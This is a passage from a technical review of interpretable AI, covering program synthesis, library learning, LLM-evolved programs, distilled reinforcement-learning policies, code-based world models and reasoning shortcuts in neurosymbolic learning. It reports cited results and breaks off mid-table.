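The simplest method is enumeration, which generates possible programs one after another and runs each on the examples. As Chaudhuri explains, a top-down search starts with an unfinished program and fills in one operation at a time, while a bottom-up search combines small complete programs into larger ones.

The number of candidate programs grows exponentially with program size. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) puts the difficulty of the search at roughly b^d, where b is the number of plausible functions at each step and d is the size of the program. With ten plausible functions at each step, there are about 100,000 programs of size five and 10^32 of size 32.

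In neurally guided search, a neural network predicts from the examples which functions the solution is likely to use, and the software tries those first. If the network narrows ten choices to three, the number of programs of size five falls to 243. The network is opaque, but this need not make the program harder to read, because anyone can run and check it without the network.

A readable program can also show users that their examples were poor. *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a user who wants a pattern that matches lists of numbers such as "1,23,5". All the user's valid examples contain an 8 and a 9, so the software returns patterns that only check for those digits. Each pattern fits on one line, and the user quickly sees the problem.

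But when a search fails, the user has no program to read. Zhang and colleagues' software could try more than 20,000 patterns in 20 seconds without finding one that worked. In their experiment, 18 students solved significantly more tasks when they could see what the software had tried and direct it elsewhere.

### Keeping a function if it saves space

Library learning makes later programs shorter by turning repeated code into functions. The usual test is compression, which means that the learner adds a function if this reduces

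size of the library + total size of the programs rewritten to use it.

*Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with three small programs. All three contain 3 plus a product, so the learner can define f(a, b) = 3 + a × b. In the table, each number, variable, operation and function name counts as one symbol. "Map" applies a calculation to each item in a list.

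| Original program | Symbols | Rewritten with f | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + (2 + 4) × 2 | 7 | f(2 + 4, 2) | 5 |
| map(3 + 4 × (3 + x), list) | 9 | map(f(4, 3 + x), list) | 7 |
| 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)) | 9 | 2 × f(x, 2 + 1) | 7 |
| Total | 25 | Total | 19 |

Each use of f saves two symbols and its definition takes five, so three uses reduce the total from 25 to 24 and the learner keeps the function. With only two uses, the definition would add more symbols than the uses saved.

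Compression finds repeated code, and whether that code matches a human concept depends on the tasks. Few people would have a name for "three plus a product", for example. Shorter programs can also take longer to read at first, because the reader has to learn what f does, just as new concepts slowed readers in the alien experiments.

### What DreamCoder learned

DreamCoder combined library learning with search guided by a neural network. It repeatedly solved as many tasks as it could, added functions to its library that compressed the solutions, and trained the network on those solutions and on random programs written with the new library. Ellis and colleagues tested it in eight domains, including list processing, text editing, drawing, building towers from blocks, and physics, typically with 100 to 200 tasks per domain.

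For lists of numbers, it learned about 20 functions. It first learned to filter a list, keeping only the items that meet some condition. It used this function to find the largest number in a list, and used that to find the nth largest. Finally, it sorted lists by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on.

DreamCoder took under ten minutes to find a sorting program that makes five function calls. The same program has 32 calls when written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding that version by brute force would take more than 10^72 years. A reader would have to work through four layers of functions to check the five-call version completely. But each layer is short, and a reader who has checked a function once can rely on it in every program that calls it.

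Many of the functions DreamCoder learned were familiar. It learned to draw polygons, circles and spirals, and to build arches, staircases and bridges. It learned 93% of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data, using functions such as the dot product and the inverse-square law. In another experiment, it started with a few basic operations from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp and reinvented standard functions such as map. That experiment took about a year of processor time, spread over 64 processors.

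The researchers identified these functions themselves and did not test whether other readers could. People had also chosen the tasks, which included physics formulas from exam revision sheets and exercises like those in introductory programming courses. A learner that compresses the solutions to such tasks may well rediscover the concepts that the task writers had in mind.

Even so, some functions had no familiar name. The physics library that Chaudhuri reproduces includes "dot product" and "inverse square", but other functions in it are labelled only with a formula, such as 2a/b and ab − cd.

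### Larger collections and functions without names

DreamCoder searched for shared code across many equivalent ways to write each program, about 10^14 in one small example. Bowers and colleagues wrote Stitch, which compares the code as written and rules out whole groups of functions that could not save enough space. Stitch can miss similarities that appear only after rewriting the code, such as that 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 both double a number. But it was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder and usually compressed programs at least as well.

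Bowers and colleagues tested Stitch on eight collections of 250 programs each, which produced technical drawings or block buildings. Stitch could add at most ten functions per collection. These functions shortened programs that Stitch had not been given by a factor of 2.6 to 11.6. A typical program for drawing nuts and bolts would shrink from about 76 symbols to 7, and one for building a castle from about 189 to 74. DreamCoder could not find any functions in these collections, even with hours of computing time.

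A careful reader can study seven symbols and ten functions, but Stitch gives its functions labels such as "fn_42" instead of names. To find out what a function does, the reader has to work through its definition, which may refer to other numbered functions.

Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *LILO* that language models also have trouble with such functions. Their system uses a language model to write programs and Stitch to extract shared functions. A language model then names and describes each function, based on its code and examples of its use. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs, without the enumerative search that the full system adds.

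| Set-up | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| With unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| With named functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |

The unnamed functions made the language model worse in every domain. Naming them recovered less than half of the loss in text editing, most of it in questions about scenes and none of it in drawing. The full system did best, but a language model with the same enumerative search and no library did almost as well in two domains. The library helped most clearly in drawing, where the full system solved 49% of tasks on average, compared with 38% without the library, although the full system's results varied widely between runs. These scores measure how well software used the functions, so they are only indirect evidence about human readers.

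Some of the names were good. LILO named a pattern that matches a, e, i, o or u "vowel_regex", and then used it to define a function that replaces consonants. Others were vague or wrong:

| Name | Problem |
|---|---|
| turtle_loop_move_rotate | The function draws polygons, but the name only describes the pen's movements. |
| double_length_loop_move_rotate | The description says that the length doubles at each step. In fact, every side has the same length, twice the standard one. |
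| turtle_loop_draw_pentagon_spiral | LILO used the function for tasks that asked for pentagons in a row. |
| filter_objects_by_material | The description says that it selects objects of "the specified material", but it always selects metal ones. |

Grand and colleagues point out the first two problems. They also note that the language model names functions in sequence and sometimes repeats a statement that was true of an earlier function but not of the current one. One mistake can therefore spread through a library. A wrong name does not change what a function computes, so the programs still solve their tasks and running them does not reveal the error.

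### Do systems reuse the functions they learn?

Learning what a function does is more worthwhile if it appears in fifty programs than in one. Stitch's compression test ensures some reuse, at least in the programs it extracts functions from. Library-learning systems built on language models do not always have such a test.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two of these systems. LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs that software can check, and it learned more than 20,000 lemmas, smaller results that might help in later proofs. According to the logs of its successful proofs, 1,233 of these lemmas reached the part of the system that writes proofs, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE, which writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions, ended up with 15 functions. Across 3,201 questions, it reused two of them, in a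 total of three correct answers.

In earlier reports, both systems were more accurate than simpler methods. But when Berlot-Attwell and colleagues stopped TroVE from reusing functions and kept the number of attempts the same, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested. They suggest that TroVE's gains came from making several attempts and choosing the most common answer.

In a follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with newer language models and found no lemma that it had reused word for word. In one comparison, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of problems and a simpler system solved 23.1% with the same number of attempts. But each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about six times as much, and with equal budgets the scores were 23.8% and 23.1%.

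Berlot-Attwell and colleagues caution that TroVE's questions may have had too little in common for reuse to help. Even if that explains the result, a library whose entries are rarely reused does little for a reader. At one minute per lemma, LEGO-Prover's 20,000 lemmas would take more than 330 hours to read, and hardly any of them would help the reader understand a second proof.

### Evolving programs with language models

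Large language models can also write programs in ordinary languages such as Python. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, which gives a language model some of the best programs found so far and asks for a new version. Separate software runs and scores the new program, and FunSearch keeps it for later rounds if it works. The method improved on the best-known results for several mathematical problems.

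AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to larger programs. *The Little Scientist* (2026) says that FunSearch alters short fragments of code and AlphaEvolve whole codebases. Google DeepMind's report on AlphaEvolve gives 10 to 20 lines for FunSearch and up to hundreds for AlphaEvolve.

People sometimes learned something from reading the short programs. One FunSearch problem concerned admissible sets, which mathematicians use to build large collections of points with no three in a line. When the researchers read a program that produced an admissible set, they noticed that the set stayed the same if they rotated the coordinates within certain groups of three. They then searched only for sets with this symmetry, which made the search much smaller and improved their result.

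AlphaEvolve also produced a rule a few lines long for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google chose this rule over a neural network partly because engineers could read and debug it.

People can also use a result without understanding the program that found it. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new records, at a cost of $28, on a website that lists the best-known ways to pack circles into a shape. The system is a single Python script that calls a language model once per round. Separate software checks each packing, so a record is valid even if nobody can explain how the evolved program found it. A lender could not rely on a loan program this way, because no software can check whether a new applicant will repay.

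Searches like FunSearch produce too many programs for anyone to read them all. According to *The Little Scientist*, FunSearch needed two million programs to find one admissible set. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Its open code lets outsiders inspect the search method, but they still have to work out what each evolved program does.

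People also need to understand the scoring software. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led it to valid solutions. A readable program can still solve the wrong problem because its users left out a constraint.

### Does selection for high scores make code harder to read?

Evolved code may become harder to read than it looks. A search that keeps the highest-scoring programs will keep an extra branch that raises the score slightly, however much harder it makes the program to follow. The language model will probably still write tidy names and comments, because it learned from code that people wrote, but the search won't weed out wrong comments because they don't lower the score.

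These systems sometimes select for more than score. FunSearch favours shorter programs when it chooses which ones to show the language model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve can use program length and complexity to keep its collection of programs varied. This may preserve some short programs, but it does not ensure that the final program is short.

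Other searches do not directly favour short programs. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system, to find codes that protect quantum computers from errors. It kept its programs varied in the number of codes they found and the range of cases they covered. Typical edits changed exponents, added branches for new strategies or reordered steps. Such edits can make a program steadily longer unless later ones remove code.

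*Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) argues that when an evolved program has several interacting parts, a language model has difficulty interpreting its full code and a single score. Recording feedback on each part made the search faster and more consistent, and it found better programs. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that explains and compares evolved programs for human users and lets them merge or ban programs. These tools suggest that names and comments are not enough to make a large evolved program clear. But the difficulty may come from size alone, and a human-written program of the same length might be just as hard to follow.

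In LILO, a language model reads the existing code before it writes the next program, so good names can raise later scores, as they did in text editing. A search may therefore favour helpful names indirectly. The effect is weak, though, since LILO's library still contained a function whose description misstated what it doubled.

The evidence that readable-looking code can mislead is therefore stronger than the evidence that selecting for high scores makes code harder to understand. Researchers could test the second claim by asking people to predict the behaviour of programs from early and late in a search, and comparing the results with those for human-written programs of the same length for the same task.

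## Do programs that act in or simulate an environment stay readable?

A program that plays a game or controls a robot runs many times a second, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Researchers have built two kinds of readable program for such tasks. A *policy* takes the current state of the environment and returns an action. A *world model* takes the state and a possible action and predicts what will happen next, so planning software can compare actions before choosing one.

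### Turning a neural policy into a tree

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Neural networks suit this well because a learner can adjust their weights gradually. To get a readable policy, researchers often train a network and then train a tree or program to imitate it, a method called distillation.

The simplest way to turn a trained network into a decision tree is to record what the network does in each state it visits and fit a tree to the records. But the tree will make small mistakes, and these can lead to states that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples. DAgger therefore lets the tree act and records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches. It adds these records to the data, fits a new tree and repeats.

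VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, also gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters. The weight of a state s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first, and the minimum is over all actions. If the network expects 10 points but the worst action would leave it with 2, the state has a weight of 8. If every action leads to 10 points, the weight is 0 and the tree can ignore that state. A small tree can then use its few tests on the decisions that affect the score. In the same year, Verma and colleagues distilled networks into programs, an approach they called programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning.

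*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) objects that some later papers call their policies interpretable without trying to measure interpretability. It also criticises the VIPER paper for measuring a tree's readability by its number of nodes, since a single decision uses only one path through the tree.

### From toy control problems to Atari games

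Kohler and colleagues distilled networks into about 40,000 small policies. These were decision trees, trees whose tests combine several inputs, linear formulas and very small neural networks. They rewrote the policies as plain Python with every operation spelled out, then measured the time each took to choose an action and its size in bytes. They used time as a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

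One of their examples is for Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. From the car's position x and velocity v, the policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| Do nothing | −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.630 |
| Push right | −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054 |

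A reader can work out the strategy from these nine constants, though it is not obvious. Near the bottom of the valley, where x is about −0.5, the policy pushes left if the car is moving left faster than about 0.009 units per step. Otherwise it pushes right, except close to top speed, when it does nothing. The policy therefore mostly pushes the car in the direction the car is already moving. One decision takes about 14 operations, well under the limit of 100 that Slack and colleagues suggested, but a run of 100 steps takes about 1,400.

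On simple control tasks like this one, the small policies almost always matched the networks they imitated. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse on average. Some fairly simple policies still solved Pong, which has 20 numbers in its state, and a running-robot task, which has 17. The most complex policies, however, failed at Pong. None of the policies solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numbers in its state and 18 possible actions.

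The type of policy that best balanced score and simplicity also depended on the task. It was a tree in Pong and a small neural network in Lunar Lander. Of the task features Kohler and colleagues examined, the number of inputs best predicted how complex good policies would be.

Seaquest may still have a readable policy despite this failure, because only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari games and the researchers limited the size of the trees. A larger tree might succeed, but it would be harder to read. The Atari policies received a list of named objects with their positions instead of pixels, which made the task considerably easier.

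Kohler and colleagues did not test human readers. They argue that their measurements agree with earlier user studies, in which people found trees easier than networks. The measurements agree when simplicity is judged by the time taken to choose an action, but a network can be simpler than a tree when judged by file size.

Kohler and colleagues also tested how quickly software could verify the neural policies. A typical question for Lunar Lander is whether the policy would ever push the craft downwards when it is close to the ground. Proof time rose exponentially with the complexity of the network, as the theory of Barceló and colleagues suggests. The test excluded trees because they need different software, so the times would not be comparable.

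Such a proof covers only the program's choice of action. Proving that the craft will never crash also requires a model of the environment that predicts how the craft moves after each action.

### PoE-World: one small program for each law

Language models can write world models as ordinary code. In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes a single Python program and revises it when its predictions are wrong. This works in simple grid games, but Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PoE-World* that it breaks down in more complex environments, because a large program is hard to find and to correct locally.

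Their system, PoE-World, learns hundreds of small programs instead. PoE stands for "product of experts", and each expert is a program that describes one causal law, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The system works as follows:

1. Someone records less than a minute of play. An object detector turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions and velocities.
2. The software describes short stretches of play in words, and a language model suggests reasons for each change. For example, the player may have started moving upwards because of contact with a ladder.
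3. The language model turns each reason into a Python function.
4. The software treats each function as a probability distribution. The value that the function predicts gets most of the probability, and the other values share the rest. If the function's conditions are not met, all values are equally likely.
5. The learner gives each law a weight and combines all the laws into one prediction. It chooses the weights that make the recorded play most probable, then deletes laws with a weight below 0.01.
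6. The agent plays the game using this model, and the learner repeats the process with the new observations.

If law i gives the next observation a probability of pᵢ and has a weight of θᵢ, the combined probability is proportional to

p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must cross ropes, ladders and moving floors to reach a key. They also built a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and rearranged the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores 100 for getting the key.

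| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural policy, 100,000 steps of practice | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural policy, 20 million steps of practice | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less play than the neural policies. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only method to reach the key, and the planner did so in five of nine attempts. But PoE-World lost at Pong by about 12 points on average.

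The model for Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code, while WorldCoder's had fewer than 100. The shorter model was easier to read but badly wrong, letting the player fly around the map and fire bullets that do not exist in the game. Even the longer model predicted the next frame exactly in only 31% of random test frames, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's.

These figures compare two learners on one game, so they do not show how fast code grows from one game to the next. PoE-World's code is also long partly because it is repetitive. For example, one law describes how the player moves after pressing the jump button and another describes a jump to the right, although both begin with the same upward velocity. A learner that extracted shared functions might shorten the code considerably.

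### Why readable laws can add up to an unreadable model

A typical law in PoE-World is about a dozen lines long and uses names such as "player", "ladder" and "touches". Anyone who can read Python can follow it in a minute or two. But the model's prediction depends on all the laws that apply at that moment and on their weights.

Suppose the player's horizontal velocity can only be −2, 0 or 2. One law predicts −2 because the player pressed left, and another predicts 0 because the player is holding a rope. Each law gives its own prediction a probability of 80% and the other two values 10% each. If both laws have a weight of 1, the combined model gives −2 and 0 a probability of 47% each. Raising the first law's weight to 2, without changing the text of either law, raises the probability of −2 to 88% and lowers that of 0 to 11%.

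Several weak laws can also outweigh a strong one. If ten more laws, each with a weight of only 0.2, predict 0 with the same confidence, the odds become eight to one in favour of 0. To predict what the model will do, a reader therefore has to find every law that applies, including the weak ones, and add up their weights, a problem that random forests share.

A law can also be misleading when read on its own. PoE-World learns constraints that rule out impossible scenes, and one of them requires the player's feet to line up with the top of a platform. The model accepts a scene that meets any one of the constraints, because a player climbing down a ladder can overlap a platform. Someone who read only the platform constraint would probably assume that every predicted scene must meet it.

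A reader who could work out each prediction still would not know how the agent will play. Reaching the key takes at least 100 actions, with eight options at each step, so there are 8^100 (about 2 × 10^90) possible sequences of 100 actions. The planner uses the world model to examine a small selection of these, and its choice can depend on small differences between predictions.

In a conference presentation, Piriyakulkij and colleagues said they found that modularity made learning much more scalable, but that planning is hard with a model of small movements and needs more abstract concepts. They wrote that symbolic world models "can only get us so far" because not everything in an environment is a neat object, and suggested adding neural components for fine detail.

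*Code World Model* (2026) describes a system in which code tracks the state of a virtual world and a neural network turns that state into video. People can inspect the code, but not how the network produces the video.

### OneLife: laws with explicit conditions

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar method to Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. Many events are random. The system, OneLife, learns from a single run, without rewards or goals from the researchers.

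Each law in OneLife has two parts, a condition and an effect. For example, one law applies if the player tries to mine stone and has a pickaxe, and it adds a stone to the player's inventory. The learner adjusts a law's weight only if the law applied and made a prediction about the attribute in question. Keeping conditions separate from effects should also help a reader find the relevant laws.

Khan and colleagues tested whether the model could pick out the true next state from a set that also contained impossible ones, such as one in which the player made a tool without the materials. OneLife did better than PoE-World in 16 of 23 scenarios. However, the researchers had to rebuild PoE-World for this game and gave it OneLife's method of exploring and writing laws, so the comparison mainly shows which system combines its laws better.

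| Method of setting the weights | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| OneLife | 18.7% |
| No learned weights | 13.0% |
| PoE-World | 10.8% |
| Random ranking | 8.5% |

Removing the learned weights lowered the result from 18.7% to 13.0%, so someone who reads only the laws misses part of what the model has learned. Even the best version ranked the true state first less than one time in five, although it identified the better of two plans in all three planning tests.

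Two laws about skeletons, another enemy in the game, show what the weights do. One predicts that skeletons stay where they are, which a comment in its code describes as their default behaviour. The other predicts that they either stay or move one step. Both apply to the same skeletons, and the weights determine the probability of each outcome in the combined model. Each law is easy to understand, but a reader who saw only the first would conclude that skeletons never move.

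### Mind-Studio: a single program with ordered rules

*Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) returned to a single Python program, in which the order of the laws determines which one takes effect when they conflict. A reader can follow this order in the code without adding up any weights.

The researchers compared Mind-Studio with PoE-World on four Atari games. They measured how often each model predicted the player's exact position after the planner's chosen action had continued for several frames. In Montezuma's Revenge, with the language model used for the main comparison, Mind-Studio was right 48.7% of the time and PoE-World 0.3%. Yet the planner completed five of eight stages with either model, and also with predictions from a language model that used no code.

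Mind-Studio's accuracy also varied by action. It was right about half the time when the player moved left or right, but only 1% of the time for up and never for down, even though the game is full of ladders. The program always predicts a single outcome, so it cannot represent enemies that move at random. A reader who follows its ordered rules correctly can still reach the wrong conclusion about the game, though such rules may be easier to follow than weighted ones.

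### Does the code grow with the number of levels or the number of rules?

TheoryCoder adds the more abstract concepts that PoE-World lacks. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder's two layers. The upper layer consists of abstract actions such as "push a box into a hole", each with conditions and effects. The lower layer is a Python program that predicts the result of single moves such as "up" and "left". A planner first chooses a sequence of abstract actions and then finds the moves for each one.

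The abstract actions made planning much faster. Planning one level of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, took 0.4 seconds with them and 150 seconds without. The upper layer also gives people a short description of what the agent plans to do, which a list of moves does not.

The system could often use the same program for many levels. In BabyAI, a game about following instructions, the language model wrote the program on the first level and revised it once during the next 16. In a version of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*, the system needed seven calls to the language model for 13 levels. The resulting program solved all 40 levels of another version without changes. This suggests that the code grows when a game introduces new rules, not simply when it adds levels.

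Revisions can still leave unnecessary code behind. On one level of *Baba Is You*, the program took four attempts to learn that a rock and a patch of goop both disappear when they meet, and one of those attempts added an irrelevant change about a flag. A program revised hundreds of times could accumulate many such changes.

Some newer systems try to prevent this. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent for unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The agent writes its world model in Python and is prompted to replace special cases with simpler general rules as it gathers evidence. A follow-up, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), compares versions of the agent with and without this simplification step.

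### How much did people supply?

All these systems relied on people for part of their vocabulary or structure.

| System | What people supplied | What the language model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | An object detector, a test for contact between objects, ten procedures for suggesting laws, and a planner | Hundreds of laws and a few constraints |
| OneLife | A rebuilt game that lists every object and attribute by name, with functions for looking them up | Laws with conditions and effects |
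| TheoryCoder | Abstract actions, the concepts they use, and code that checks whether those concepts apply | One program that predicts single moves |
| Mind-Studio | An object detector, and a file with the object types, possible actions and positions of walls | One program that predicts whole states |

These contributions took work and limited what the systems could do. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to correct the object detector by hand for each game, so they could not test PoE-World on the full set of Atari games. When Dong and colleagues removed Mind-Studio's file about the game, its main version's single-step accuracy fell from 46% to 24%. Ahmed and colleagues call designing abstractions tedious and point out that people can disagree about which ones are right.

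They also help explain why the laws are readable. A law about ladders is easy to follow because someone had already decided what counts as a ladder and named it. Gaines made the same observation about Shapiro's chess attributes.

A newer version, TheoryCoder-2, leaves more of this work to the language model. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) gave it a description of the goal and a few toy examples, and it wrote both the abstract actions and the code that decides when each concept applies. In one game, it learned an action for moving to a position, named it "moveontop", and reused it in two other games. The name is understandable, but a reader now has to check the generated code to find out exactly what it means.

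Surveys often describe world models as readable when they are written as code. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) calls them "interpretable, composable, and verifiable". *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also considers them verifiable, as well as reusable, but notes that each one covers a single environment, a serious limitation for building a readable model of the whole world. The papers on PoE-World, OneLife, TheoryCoder and Mind-Studio measure accuracy, game scores or compute use. None reports testing whether people could predict a model's behavior or find its mistakes.

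## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

A law about ladders is informative only if the variable called "ladder" tracks the ladders in the game. Cognitive scientists call the problem of linking symbols to the things they stand for *symbol grounding*. In PoE-World, a hand-corrected object detector supplied this link, but many other systems have to learn it from data.

### What a label contributes

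The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that symbolic models look readable mainly because of their labels. His example is a causal model in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either can make the pavement wet, and wet pavement is slippery. The software never uses the meanings of these words, so replacing them with random strings would not change the result of any calculation. The same code could describe how the season affects a person's room temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects work the next day.

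For Wentworth, interpreting a model means finding out what its parts correspond to in the world. Researchers who find a neuron that responds to trees have to check that it does so reliably, and a variable named "tree" needs the same check. Wentworth even sees an advantage in neural networks, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means.

Several replies to the essay object that people usually design the structure of the models they call interpretable. Such a model is readable because someone decided in advance what each variable means and how the variables interact, and a neural network with hand-set weights would be readable for the same reason. One reply says that most program-synthesis systems are readable because their designers chose a space of programs with meaningful parts. Another points out that nobody has time to label a billion nodes in a learned model.

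Structure narrows down what a symbol can mean. If the names were removed from the sprinkler model, a reader could still tell which node is the season, because it is the only one with no cause. But rain and the sprinkler have the same cause and the same effect, so a reader couldn't tell them apart from the diagram alone. The reader would need the model's probabilities, and would have to know that it rains more in spring and people water their lawns more in summer. Neurosymbolic systems often have to learn their symbols from rules with this kind of ambiguity.

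### Right sums from wrong digits

In a standard test for these systems, a neural network labels two handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and a fixed rule adds the labels. The training data include the correct sum but not the correct digit labels. A *reasoning shortcut* is an incorrect way of labelling the digits that still produces the right sums.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), illustrates this with two training examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. If the network reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, both sums are still right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

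If two different digits may share a label, ten ordered pairs of labels add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 labellings fit the data. Only one of them is correct. The table shows how many labellings remain when the training data contain more information.

| Training data | Labellings that fit |
|---|---|
| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
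| The sums, the products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
| The two sums, and 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 |
| The two sums, 5 + 5 = 10, and 5 + 3 = 8 | 1 |

With just these two examples, the network could still swap 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, because neither a sum nor a product depends on the order of the numbers. The survey's claim that sums and products together leave only the correct labelling is therefore not quite right in this case.

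Shortcuts matter more in the survey's driving example, where a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights always makes the car stop when it should. But when the car stops for a pedestrian, the system will explain the stop by reporting a red light that is not there. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could hit pedestrians. A formal proof that the car stops for everything labelled "pedestrian" would not show that it stops for pedestrians, because the network gives them a different label.

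### How the number of shortcuts grows

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. Pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable in the driving rule, just as rain and the sprinkler are in Wentworth's diagram. More data cannot remove such a symmetry, because both labellings give the right answer in every possible case.

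The number of shortcuts grows quickly. If M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, a network can map each of them to any of the M, which gives M^M possible mappings. With three yes-or-no concepts for pedestrians, red lights and green lights, there are eight combinations. The car may go in one of them and must stop in the other seven. That allows 7^7 = 823,543 mappings that always give the right answer, and all but one are shortcuts.

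For two-digit addition, multiplying M^M over all 19 possible sums, where M is the number of digit pairs with a given sum, gives about 5 × 10^78 mappings, even if the training data include every pair of digits. This assumes that the network sees both images at once, so it can read a 3 and a 1 as two 2s. If the same network has to read each image separately, there are no shortcuts. A pair of 3s adds up to 6, so the label for 3 can only be 3, and the same is true of every other digit.

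Reading inputs separately does not always ensure that symbols mean what their names say. If the task is to say whether two bits differ, a network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still give the right answer every time. Separate reading reduces the number of such shortcuts in this task from 15 to one, which is this swap.

The ten yes-or-no concepts in the first section have 1,024 combinations, and there are 1,024^1,024 ways to map these combinations to one another, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The rules and training data have to rule out all the wrong mappings before the reader can rely on the names.

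### How often networks learn shortcuts

A network may not learn a shortcut even when the task allows one. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) measured how often networks learn shortcuts under three methods of combining networks with rules. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer from the probabilities of the concepts. Semantic Loss trains an ordinary network with a penalty for breaking the rules. Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

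The researchers trained each system on every pair of digits until they had 30 models with nearly perfect answers. They found shortcuts in 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the Semantic Loss models and all the Logic Tensor Networks. When the networks had to read each digit separately, no model learned a shortcut.

In a second experiment, the networks still read each digit separately, but the data included only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can then get the sums right while reading even digits as odd and odd digits as even, because 4 + 8 and 3 + 9, for instance, both make 12. The systems' F1 scores were between 85 and 99 out of 100 for the sums but below 1 for the digits.

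Marconato and colleagues tried several remedies. Reconstruction requires the network to redraw the images from its labels, which is difficult if two digits share a label. An entropy penalty encourages the network to use all the labels. Concept supervision gives the network some of the correct digits during training.

| Remedy | Digits, DeepProbLog | Digits, Semantic Loss | Digits, Logic Tensor Networks |
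|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Concept supervision | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Entropy penalty and concept supervision | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No remedy worked well alone. Reconstruction fails because a network that consistently swaps digits can still redraw them. Combining remedies worked much better, but Semantic Loss still labelled most digits wrongly even though it scored above 99 on the sums. Training on another task as well was more effective. In a separate experiment with only three pairs of digits, all three systems scored about zero on the digits after learning addition alone, but between 98 and 100 after learning addition and multiplication together.

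The researchers also tested DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four actions.

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
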